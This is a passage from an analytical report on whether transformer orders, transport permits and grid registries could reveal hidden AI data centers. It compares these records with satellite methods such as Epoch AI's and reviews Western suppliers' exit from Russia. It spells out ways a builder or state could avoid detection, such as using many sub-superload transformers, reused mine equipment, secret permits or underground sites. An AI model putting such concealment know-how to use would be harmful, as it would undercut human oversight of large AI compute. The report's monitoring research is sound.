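There seems to be no published case of a transformer delivery revealing a data center that its builder had kept secret. An intelligence service that found a site this way might not announce it, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove that the method fails.

The nearest example involves a different kind of equipment, which sat on a trailer beside a road in Cherokee County, Georgia, for more than two weeks. Quinton Palmer, who lives nearby, said his videos of what looked like a giant industrial fan had more than 2 million views. Commenters told him it was for an AI data center. CBS News' *Giant industrial equipment left beside Georgia road sparks questions and viral videos* reported that officials had not identified the equipment or its owner, and that nobody had confirmed a link to a data center. The county has suspended data center construction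 into 2027, but the equipment may only have been passing through.

The commenters' guess would often be wrong for a transformer too. *Huge 195-tonne transformer arrives at big battery site* (Parkinson, 2026) describes a 1,300 km road trip to a battery that will store power for the Australian grid. The transformer delivered to Three Mile Island is connected with data centers, because Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for them, but an observer who followed the transformer would find only the power plant.

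Deliveries also come late in a project. The foundation has to be ready when the transformer arrives, so by then the site has usually been under construction for months and satellites could already have photographed it. Surveys and permit applications begin earlier, about a month before departure in the Indian case and more than a year before in the Swedish one. The transformer would usually have appeared in a factory's order book much sooner.

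Transport records cover some transformers that factory order books miss. Mortenson moved one to Abilene from a nearby substation without a new order, but a load that heavy would normally need a permit. Permits could also show where the temporary units at Abilene went next, which would help an observer avoid counting them twice.

Weight-based permits can also apply to units below the usual 100 MVA threshold. The 75 MVA transformer in the table weighs about 176,000 pounds without oil, so with a truck and trailer it would be a superload in Pennsylvania. A builder could probably stay under the superload limit with 50 MVA units, assuming each weighs 65 tons without oil and its truck and trailer weigh 35 tons. A gigawatt campus would then need 23 of them, including a spare, compared with five 300 MVA units.

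The smaller loads would still need ordinary overweight permits, because the standard limit for a truck on US interstate highways is 80,000 pounds, but they would cause far less disruption. T&D World's *FirstEnergy Installs First New Transformer in Lakewood Reliability Upgrade* describes a 55-ton unit that traveled nearly 500 miles from Virginia to Ohio in five days. An observer might notice 23 such deliveries to one address, but would have to search routine permits as well as superload permits.

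A government that wants to hide its own data center can withhold all these records, at least if it buys from a domestic factory. It can issue the permits in secret, provide the escort and close the roads at night without explanation. Residents might still film the convoy, but officials could say the transformer was for a power station.

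## Building without ordering a new transformer

A builder that reuses electrical equipment places no new order with a transformer maker. Builders usually do this to save time. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, 2026) describes two new data centers in Silicon Valley that stand finished but idle because the equipment to supply their power isn't available. *Beating the Transformer Bottleneck*, a sponsored article by Maddox Industrial Transformer, which sells and rebuilds transformers, cites an estimate that each month of delay costs a data center developer about $14.2 million. At that rate, a six-month delay would cost $85 million, while five large power transformers would cost about $19 million at $3.8 million each, the average for HD Hyundai Electric's Alabama plant. A builder can therefore afford to pay well above the normal price for equipment that already exists.

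Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view about power supply as a whole in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*. They consider existing assets the most practical way to sustain or add generating capacity in the near term, because permits, regulation and supply chains limit what anyone can build before 2030.

### Beside a power plant

A data center next to a power plant can draw electricity directly from it, an arrangement called co-location. *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) attributes co-location's appeal to speed. A large user gets power from a plant that is already running, instead of waiting years for new generators to connect to the grid of PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. The paper cites estimates that PJM will gain 2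 to 3 GW of new supply a year, compared with 5 to 7 GW of new data center demand.

The best-known case is at Susquehanna, a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania majority-owned by Talen Energy. In 2024 Talen announced the sale of a 960 MW data center campus, connected directly to the plant, to Amazon, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Later that year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, rejected an agreement that would have let the plant send more power directly to the campus.

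Utility Dive reports that Talen and Amazon then signed a contract for 1,920 MW and agreed to move their existing 300 MW arrangement to ordinary grid supply, which doesn't need FERC's approval. The local utility, PPL, would deliver the power, and Talen planned to make the change during a refueling outage in spring 2026, according to POWER magazine.

Building a data center next to a power plant doesn't usually reduce the number of transformers it needs. If it connects on the grid side of the plant's step-up transformers, it still needs its own transformers to lower the voltage again. With 300 MVA units, a 300 MW load needs two transformers and a spare, and a 960 MW load needs four and a spare, the same as anywhere else on the grid.

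A data center could in principle connect between the generator and its step-up transformer, where the voltage is typically 13.8 to 25 kV. Plants often supply their own pumps and fans from this point. But 300 MW at 24 kV is about 7,600 amperes, more than an ordinary medium-voltage breaker can carry. The data center would also lose power whenever the generator stopped, unless grid power could flow back through the step-up transformer.

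Co-location can make a site look smaller in grid records than it is. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW load that sits beside 900 MW of generation and buys only 100 MW of firm service from the grid. If all the power arrives at transmission voltage, the site still needs step-down transformers for 1,000 MW. The transformer order would then be a better guide to the site's size than the grid contract.

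Land-use decisions can reveal such a project long before it draws power. Talen wanted to rezone farmland for data centers near its 1,504 MW Montour gas plant, also in Pennsylvania, but the county's commissioners refused in February 2026. Good (2026) reports that Talen still intends to sign a 1 GW data center contract for delivery in 2028.

### US rules in late 2026

PJM's rules for co-location were still incomplete at the start of December 2026. A year earlier, FERC had found the existing rules unclear and told PJM to offer services for customers that can limit their use of the grid. One is an interim service that a customer can use until the necessary grid upgrades are complete (FERC, 2026). In June 2026, FERC largely upheld this decision and ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for large loads.

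On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for connecting data centers and other large loads. One reason was that PJM's rules for cutting power to loads that lack matching new generation intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM filed a new proposal on November 16 and wants several of the changes to take effect on March 16, 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*). Customers of the new services would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes, and would lose the service if they twice failed to do so when told.

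PJM also proposes a registry that could be more useful for monitoring than a list of transformer orders. It would record existing loads of 50 MW or more at a single location, and PJM would study any increase, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. At 1.3 kW per chip, 50 MW is enough for about 38,000 H100s. Because the registry would record load rather than equipment, it would include sites that reuse old transformers or have only units below 100 MVA. A government could probably get access to it more easily than a private researcher.

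New York's grid operator proposes the same 50 MW threshold but would add together loads within two miles and two grid connection points of each other. The operator for much of the Midwest proposes a public dashboard, which might let outsiders follow large projects there. Holland & Knight emphasizes that the six proposals don't form a national system.

Existing rules let electricity suppliers subtract a customer's on-site generation when they calculate its peak demand, which makes data centers look smaller in grid accounts. PJM's proposal would also cap this subtraction at 50 MW, with exemptions for some existing users. However, FERC's definition of co-located load covers only users attached to a plant that has or plans a connection to PJM's grid, so it would exclude a data center whose power station never connects.

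### On-site generators

xAI's first building in Memphis shows how little electrical capacity an old factory may provide. The former Electrolux plant came with a 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main at the road. In May 2025 only 8 MW of the site's 150 MW of grid power came from an existing substation next door, according to MLGW (2025). The new substation supplied the rest.

xAI didn't wait for that substation. Cleanview dates the start of operations to September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. In January 2025 the company was still using temporary generators while it waited for its first 150 MW of grid power, Fortune (2025) reported. The Greater Memphis Chamber confirms that gas turbines ran the first phase's chips until the grid connection was ready. It also records 150 MW of batteries on the site, which help it through outages and periods of high demand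 on the grid.

Mobile turbines and engines usually generate at medium voltage, so their power can reach nearby buildings without passing through a large power transformer. xAI has used a similar arrangement on a larger scale for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center. According to Cleanview, it generates power at a former Duke Energy plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends it to the buildings over medium-voltage lines. The old plant still has high-voltage lines to a nearby public gas plant.

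The amount of current required limits the scale of this approach. At 34.5 kV, one gigawatt would need about 30 circuits of 600 amperes each, while 150 MW would need five. A builder whose power station is very large or several miles away would probably transmit at a higher voltage, which would require transformers at both ends. Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) reports that some data center developers are buying transformers for on-site generation to avoid the wait for a grid connection, so generating power on site does not always eliminate the need to order transformers.

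On-site generation leaves other records. xAI had to apply to the county health department for its turbines, and it paid for a new 8-inch connection to the gas main. MLGW supplied the gas but had no authority over the turbines, so its electricity records alone would not have included the turbines' output.

### Old factories, coal plants and mines

Cryptocurrency mines are often easier to convert than factories because they already use large amounts of power for computing. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, says miners can build faster than traditional data center companies partly because they already have access to power and partly because they are more willing to take technical and business risks.

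The sites vary greatly in size. Core Scientific is converting its mine in Pecos, Texas, where it will reuse about 300 MW of mining power and plans to reach 1.5 GW, according to crypto.news. Data Center Frontier's *Moses Lake Moves From Bitcoin to AI and HPC* describes an 18 MW mine in Washington State that Keel Infrastructure is converting and hopes to commission in 2027. Hyperscale Data's site in Michigan was a factory from 1972, then a cryptocurrency mine, and now has 30 MW for AI and other computing. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* reports plans for 340 MW, of which on-site gas generation would supply 40 MW.

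A mine's transformers may be able to carry the new load but leave no margin for a failure. Miners usually built with little redundancy, because an outage costs them revenue but doesn't ruin a long calculation, according to Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI*. Suppose that a mine has n equal transformers and needs all of them at full load. If its new owner wants to keep running at full load after one fails, the largest load it can support is

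new load = old load × (n − 1) ÷ n

A 300 MW mine with two transformers could then support only 150 MW, and one with four could support 225 MW. The owner could instead accept the risk, rely on batteries and generators, or add one transformer. Adding one would mean placing an order, but a small one compared with the size of the site.

Old coal plants have larger grid connections. Fortune (2025) reports that the utility Xcel Energy is replacing a coal plant in Minnesota with solar, wind and battery projects and hopes to power a group of data centers there. Amazon bought land next to the site but has paused its plans. In Texas, Xcel intends to build about 2 GW of wind and solar power, partly to serve a cryptocurrency mine that is becoming a data center complex.

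The plant's lines can carry power to the site as well as away from it, but the grid may not have enough to send. If a 1 GW data center replaces a 1 GW power plant, the region loses a gigawatt of supply and gains a gigawatt of demand, a change of 2 GW. The plant's step-up transformers could work in reverse if their lower voltage suited the new equipment. But they may be decades old, and a builder might not want to rely on them to power billions of dollars' worth of chips.

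Reusing a connection doesn't always avoid official scrutiny. In Memphis, MLGW and the regional power authority require an impact study for any new load of 5 MW or more, enough for about 3,800 H100s, even if an existing substation can supply it. A cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI data center without using more power might not need such a study, and its meter readings might not show the change.

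Construction at the site would reveal more. Keel's project has produced building permits and equipment deliveries, and any conversion also requires new servers and much more cooling. Listed mining companies also have a reason to announce these projects. Hyperscale Data told investors that the stock market undervalued miners whose sites could be converted for AI. A private owner wouldn't have this incentive.

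### Refurbished and stock units

A buyer can also find an existing transformer. Maddox Industrial Transformer buys old units from utilities, demolition contractors and recyclers, sometimes for five times their scrap value. Its workers test each one, take it apart, replace worn parts, rewind the coils if necessary, and test it again. The company says it can ship a rebuilt transformer in 1 to 4 weeks, compared with 60 to 80 weeks for a new one from a factory, and that rebuilding typically cuts the cost by 10 to 40 percent. It also keeps thousands of new transformers in stock.

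These delivery times are for distribution transformers. Maddox's example units are rated at 1 and 2 MVA, so it would take at least fifty of them to match one 100 MVA transformer. Stock units could still equip a sizable data center without anyone ordering a large power transformer, if the utility had spare capacity on an existing one nearby. A 34.5 kV circuit carrying 600 amperes delivers about 34 MW, enough for some 26,000 H100s, and the site would need about fifteen distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA.

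Large units are harder to find secondhand. A buyer needs one with the right voltages, in good condition, that a carrier can move to the site. Reuters reports that some developers refurbish older transformers to fill the gap until their new ones arrive. An observer who relied on the new order's delivery date would then expect the site to open later than it actually does. The temporary units at Abilene had the same effect.

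An observer can trace a used transformer through the previous owner's sale, the rebuilder's test results or, for a large unit, a road permit. Stock units are harder to trace. Maddox lets customers reserve production before they have settled the specifications, and it stores finished units in its yards until a site is ready. The factory's order and first delivery therefore don't have to identify the data center, so an observer would need the dealer's records.

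### The dispute over the shortage

Some sellers claim that buyers could get new transformers quickly if they looked beyond the largest makers. Patrick Tarver, who owns a small brokerage called Bolt Electrical, told POWER magazine that "there is not a shortage". He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the engineering drawings. He acts for factories in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere, adds 12 to 15 percent to their price, and says he still charges much less than the big manufacturers.

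Wood Mackenzie's figures suggest a tighter market than Tarver describes, with supply 30 percent below US demand in 2025 and an average wait of 128 weeks. Tarver's 14 months, or about 61 weeks, starts only after the drawings are approved, but design and approval would have to take another 67 weeks to explain the difference. Some factories probably have shorter queues than the average. Tarver has an obvious interest in saying so, and POWER magazine notes that his claim is hard to check without evidence from more manufacturers and buyers.

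Orders placed with smaller makers support part of his argument, because they show that capacity exists outside the largest firms, even at high voltages. In March 2026 the Turkish maker Astor announced contracts worth $769 million with four US companies. LS Electric of South Korea won a $312 million order in November 2025 to supply 525 kV transformers for a new data center in the southeastern United States. But Astor's deliveries run from 2026 to 2028 and LS Electric's from 2027 to 2029, which doesn't suggest that either had much idle capacity. Michael Novev of Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that the current manufacturing expansion is unlikely to end the US shortage within five years.

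Tarver blames utilities' lists of approved vendors, which keep unfamiliar suppliers from reaching the people who could choose them. Utilities keep these lists for reasons including testing standards, cybersecurity and domestic content rules. A data center company that owns its substation can set its own purchasing rules and may find it easier to use a broker. If so, brokers matter more for monitoring data centers than their share of the whole transformer market would suggest.

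A brokered transformer is usually new, so a factory has an order for it. The factory's records may name the broker as the buyer, though, and the factory may be one of the smaller firms that an observer hasn't approached. The broker knows both the factory and the final buyer, and its books could be useful because they combine orders from several factories. But a brokerage needs few staff and no plant, so keeping a complete list of brokers would be difficult.

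### How large a site can get

The conversions with published figures show roughly how much computing old equipment can support. The last column assumes 1.3 kW per H100 and no spare transformer.

| Site | Power already available | Planned or requested power | H100s the existing power could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | 8 MW | 300 MW | 6,000 |
| Keel, Moses Lake | 18 MW | 18 MW | 14,000 |
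| Hyperscale Data, Michigan | 30 MW | 340 MW | 23,000 |
| Core Scientific, Pecos | 300 MW | 1,500 MW | 231,000 |

Three of the four owners want at least five times as much power as their sites already have, and will probably need new large transformers to get it from the grid. Without a new transformer, an ordinary factory seems to be limited to tens of megawatts. A big mine can draw about 300 MW, or 150 to 225 MW if the owner keeps one of its two to four transformers as a spare. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs 130 MW, so a builder could fit one into a large former mine without ordering a large power transformer.

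These are only four commercial projects, and some industrial sites have much larger connections. The biggest aluminum smelters use more than a gigawatt. Their transformers often feed rectifiers at voltages that don't suit a data center, so a new owner might keep the lines and switchgear but replace the transformers. On-site generation at medium voltage has no fixed limit on capacity, but the number of cables and generators needed makes it cumbersome at a gigawatt.

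More efficient chips will also raise these limits. At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, the 300 MW at Pecos could support about four times as much computing after three years.

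## What transformer evidence adds to satellite images and permits

Researchers already use news reports, permits and satellite images to find large data centers, so transformer records are worth collecting only if they add something to these sources. If a builder reuses old equipment, transformer makers have nothing to report, but a satellite can still photograph the site.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

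According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers building its public database of AI data centers usually start by searching company announcements, news, social media and other databases. They learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times, for example. They depend on such leads because the United States has no public queue of planned data centers. Projects also often operate under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

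If a lead gives only a city or county, the researchers search satellite images of the area. In Madison County, Mississippi, they spotted newly cleared land, then buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

Unlike a warehouse or factory, a modern AI data center combines cooling equipment on the roof or around the building with rows of backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI expects almost every data center to have a substation nearby eventually, even if it first runs on its own generators.

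Permits give some details that satellite images don't show. An air quality permit gives the number and capacity of the diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the site's full load, but more and more of the largest AI data centers have much less.

To estimate power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Two formulas then give the site's IT load, which Epoch AI calls IT power, and the power of the whole facility:

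IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's full power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Cooling at a Google building in Omaha was estimated at 210.5 MW from its seven cooling towers, which have two fans each, and at about 212 MW from the water flow stated in a permit.

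Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Its researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the researchers rely on cooling because they often have little other information about power. A transformer's rating would provide some. The researchers already consider substations at some sites. At Stargate's Abilene campus, they compared six estimates of full facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. But their standard formulas use cooling equipment or chips, and the sources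 they describe don't include transformer makers' sales records.

### How much they have found

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the 15 million delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same percentage to a newer total of 20.2 million chips. If both totals are in H100-equivalents, the original 13 sites held about 12 percent of the newer total. The search covered only large sites that Epoch could confirm from public sources.

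Coverage has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and the documentation gives 46 percent for December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the remaining computing capacity is probably not secret, because the database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and the researchers say they may have missed many sites below 100 MW.

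Transformer records would be least useful for those smaller sites. Nearly all of them can operate without a 100 MVA transformer, so a register with the usual threshold would miss almost the same sites as the database does.

### Where images contradicted a company's timeline

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two are not fully independent.

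The Emirati site is a 100 MW data center that Khazna is developing in Ajman. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the previous day shows disturbed earth. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study notes, but its schedule also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase.

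A transformer maker's delivery date might have shown earlier that the first schedule was unrealistic. If the maker had promised the main transformers for 2026, the site could hardly have opened on grid power in 2025. An early delivery would have been much weaker evidence of an on-time opening, because a transformer can sit in storage while construction falls behind.

Images can also make a site look more advanced than it is. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight Abilene buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is consistent with two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates the third and fourth buildings to late May. Transformer records wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because they would show only that the site could receive power.

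Thermal images are better evidence of use. SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50 MW building in Vineland that had a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place and there was a substation beside the site, but the roof was uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running.

### The smallest sites that images reveal

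According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite images are better for following a known project than for finding an unknown one, because a data center's buildings may look too ordinary. Size seems to make a large difference. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's image classifier, *Data Center Classifier* (2025), found every test site above 10 MW but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

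Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, since a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

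Cooling equipment gives some reason to expect a limit near that size. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters but usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, so one beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

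These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a builder conceals it, observers can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Most clusters in this range need less than 100 MVA, and the largest could split their load between two smaller transformers. A register of units above 100 MVA would therefore miss most of the sites that a builder could plausibly hide from satellites. Lowering the threshold to 10 MVA would catch more of them, but a 13 MW site could still stay below it by using three 5 MVA distribution transformers.

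### Estimating a visible site's power from its substation

When a site is already visible in satellite images, a transformer record can add how much power each transformer can carry, which images don't show. A good image of an outdoor substation shows how many transformers there are. But substations in China are often inside buildings, as are some in the Emirates, so an image may not show even the number.

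The Federation of American Scientists study estimated the capacity of a substation at xAI's first Memphis site from its size. The local utility had published an image that labeled one substation 8 MW and a planned one 150 MW. A third substation looked about as large as the planned one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility later gave a matching figure, which brought the site's total to 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The substations gave a more precise estimate, but only because the utility had published a capacity to compare with. Transformer makers could supply the ratings at sites where the utility publishes nothing.

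The calculation is simple:

maximum load = number of transformers × rating × power factor

Suppose an image shows five transformers and the maker's records give a rating of 300 MVA for each. The table shows the steps of the estimate, assuming a power factor of 0.95 and a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five transformers at full load | 5 × 300 × 0.95 | 1,425 MW |
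| Four at full load, one spare | 4 × 300 × 0.95 | 1,140 MW |
| IT power with one spare | 1,140 ÷ 1.4 | 814 MW |
| Average use, at 60–80% of capacity | 1,140 × 0.6 to 0.8 | 684–912 MW |

The range in the last row comes from Epoch AI, which attributes the gap between capacity and average use to idle time and maintenance. The first row is the safest upper limit, because an observer may not know whether the owner keeps a spare. Many transformers have a higher rating with fans than without, so the calculation should use the higher figure. Even then the limit isn't absolute, because an owner can exceed that rating for a while in cold weather.

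Counting a spare transformer as usable overstates a site's capacity by 25 percent if the site has five transformers including the spare, and by 100 percent if it has two, so the method is least accurate at sites with few transformers.

Planned expansion can cause a much larger error. The next table compares the capacity of Abilene's two substations, as the contractor Mortenson describes them, with the full-load power of the buildings in operation. It uses the dates in Epoch AI's timeline and the estimate of 147 MW per building.

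| Date | Substation capacity | Buildings operating | Their full-load power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 200 MW | 1 | 147 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | 200 MW | 2 | 294 MW |
| March 24, 2026 | 1,200 MW | 2 | 294 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | 1,200 MW | 4 | 588 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | 1,200 MW | 6 | 882 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | 1,200 MW | 8 | 1,176 MW |

In March 2026 the substations could supply four times what the working buildings needed. By November their capacity was 2 percent above the estimated full load. An observer who knew the transformer ratings in March would have overestimated the site's size at the time but predicted its final size closely.

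That prediction is useful because order books could show a site's planned size before satellites have anything to photograph. Epoch AI found that the sites in its first database took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. A builder who needs one year and waits the average 128 weeks for transformers must order them about a year and a half before construction starts. But plans can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and any transformers it had ordered for that phase would have made the site look larger than it was.

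In the December row, the two buildings' estimated full load was higher than the substation's stated capacity. Epoch AI still considered the substation sufficient for both, perhaps because a 2024 expansion had raised its capacity. The site also had gas turbines, which could have supplied the difference. A grid substation limits only the power that comes from the grid, so an observer has to add any on-site generation to estimate the site's total power capacity.

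An estimate based on grid substations would miss all the power at some sites. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than five hundred 4.25 MW gas engines, or over 2.1 GW. Satellite images and air quality permits are much better sources for such a site.

Even a good estimate of power leaves the amount of computing uncertain. The Abilene campus has about 0.8 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. Based on the estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 2.1 kW, largely because its chips are less efficient. The same substation could therefore support about 2.6 times as much computing with Abilene's chips as with Huawei's.

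### A site hidden from images

A builder could put a data center underground or inside an existing factory. Satellite images might then show a substation or a power line but not what it supplies. A transformer record would help if it gave a delivery address where the observer knew of no large user of electricity. Delivery permits might give the same address if the maker didn't report the delivery.

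A transformer's delivery address could also show observers where to place seismic sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these sensors can detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, and consider them useful for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching a country. The builder could defeat the sensors by damping the vibrations.

A disguised data center is harder to detect when its cover facility would also need large transformers. If a data center is inside a working steel plant, both the satellite images and the transformer order would seem consistent with a steel plant. An observer would need to compare the transformers' capacity with the power that the plant's declared equipment uses. A plant that needs 50 MW but has just bought four 100 MVA transformers would deserve an inspection. This comparison requires production data or utility records, which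 a foreign observer may not have.

Transformer records would help more against a private builder than against a state that can order from its own factories, because the private builder would have to deceive the transformer maker as well as hide the building.

### A visible site of unknown purpose

Transformer ratings could help most with buildings that look like warehouses. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover this design. If a 100 MVA transformer supplied only such a building, it would rule out an ordinary warehouse and put an upper limit on the building's load.

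A transformer's rating wouldn't rule out a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. These mines can have the same steady load and the same transformers as an AI data center.

Cooling equipment sometimes distinguishes AI from other computing. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI identified two zones with the heavy cooling that AI requires and a third without it. Colored streaks around the fans, which appear in satellite images when the fans are spinning, showed that some of the buildings were running. All three zones need electricity, so a transformer order would not have distinguished them unless it listed a separate load for each.

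A substation can also serve more than one user, and the Federation of American Scientists study warns that a substation beside a data center may not supply it. In Lordstown, Ohio, a Stargate data center of up to 0.3 GW will share a site with an AI server factory. Epoch AI expects the data center to use grid power because the factory already has a substation. The rating of that substation would limit the combined load of the factory and the data center, but an observer would need separate meter readings to know how much power went to computing.

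## What happened when Western suppliers left Russia

A government that wanted to stop a data center could try to get transformer makers to refuse the order. The closest available test of this is Russia, where the main Western suppliers stopped taking orders after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They included Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and General Electric, whose energy business is now GE Vernova. These three had between 25 and 50 percent of world power transformer sales in 2018, based on the European Commission's market share ranges. ABB and Schneider Electric, which sell medium-voltage equipment, also left.

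### What the suppliers stopped

Western suppliers first stopped taking new orders. ABB refused them from the start of the war but fulfilled a small number of existing contracts. Siemens Energy (2023) says it also suspended new business when the invasion began. Schneider Electric put new investments and international shipments of new orders on hold from February 24, the day of the invasion, according to tEDmag's *Schneider Electric Completes Sale of Russian Operations*. Halting shipments could affect only part of its Russian sales, because five plants inside the country made more than 60 percent of what it sold there (Interfax, 2022).

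General Electric (2022) suspended its Russian operations in March but continued to supply essential medical equipment and support "existing power services". It serviced gas turbines already running at Russian power plants for another 15 months.

The other four companies sold their Russian businesses, mostly to local managers or Russian investors.

| Seller | What it sold | Date | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
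| Siemens Energy | 65 percent of a gas turbine venture | July–September 2022 | Inter RAO |
| Siemens Energy | Transformer plant in Voronezh | October 2022 | Inter RAO |
| Schneider Electric | Russian business | Agreement in July 2022 | Local managers |
| Schneider Electric | 60 percent of the company that manages its Samara plant | Presidential permission in October 2022 | Acron Industry |
| Hitachi Energy | Russian business | January 2023 | Local managers |
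| ABB | Russian division | Reported in May 2025 | Concept Invest |

The factories stayed in Russia. Hitachi Energy (2023) said its experienced local staff would be able to run the business. The Voronezh plant went to Inter RAO, a state-controlled power company, through a Dutch subsidiary, according to Interfax's *Inter RAO acquires power engineering assets of Siemens Energy in Russia*. Hart Energy's *Siemens Energy sells Russia-based gas turbine JV* reports that Inter RAO said it would use the plant to help produce more turbine components in Russia. The plant's transformer output may therefore have changed after the sale.

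ABB's Russian business had shrunk to almost nothing before it changed hands. *Didn't Hurry to Leave* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that the division's revenue fell 99.9 percent, from 23 billion rubles in 2021 to 24 million in 2024. ABB had put most of its Russian staff on leave in March 2022, so the fall mainly reflects how completely it had withdrawn.

A Western supplier could stop selling to Russia in a day, but it needed official permission to sell its assets there. In February 2023, Siemens Energy was still waiting for the Russian president to approve the sale of its local holding company.

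### What sanctions required and what firms chose

The first refusals came before the main European restrictions on energy equipment. The House of Commons Library's *Sanctions against Russia* (2023) dates the EU's announcement of an export ban on energy industry equipment to March 15, 2022. ABB, Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric had begun turning away new business about three weeks earlier. They probably expected such bans, so their decisions weren't independent of government pressure.

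It is harder to tell whether the suppliers that left Russia entirely chose to go or were legally required to. ABB cited both the war and the sanctions. Siemens Energy said in the summer of 2022 that EU sanctions were substantially affecting its Russian business and that staying was no longer justified, according to Interfax's *Siemens Energy continues winding down Russian assets*. Hitachi Energy cited only "the current environment". ABB (2024) describes its refusal to do business with Russia, even indirectly, as company policy.

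General Electric is the clearest case of a supplier stopping service because the law required it. Leave Russia, a website that tracks corporate withdrawals, reports that US sanctions on engineering services took effect on June 18, 2023, and that the company stopped servicing turbines the next day. Lidia Kelly of Reuters, citing the newspaper Kommersant, wrote that it did so "without explanation", but the timing strongly suggests that the sanctions were the reason.

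It is less certain when European makers lost the right to export large transformers. *Overview of EU sanctions against Russia 2014 2024* (2024) lists electric transformers among the goods that the EU added to an export ban in February 2024. By then, Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy had already sold their Russian businesses. But EU Reporter describes the same measure as a ban on drone components, including "electronic transformers", which are tiny parts. Earlier bans may already have covered grid equipment.

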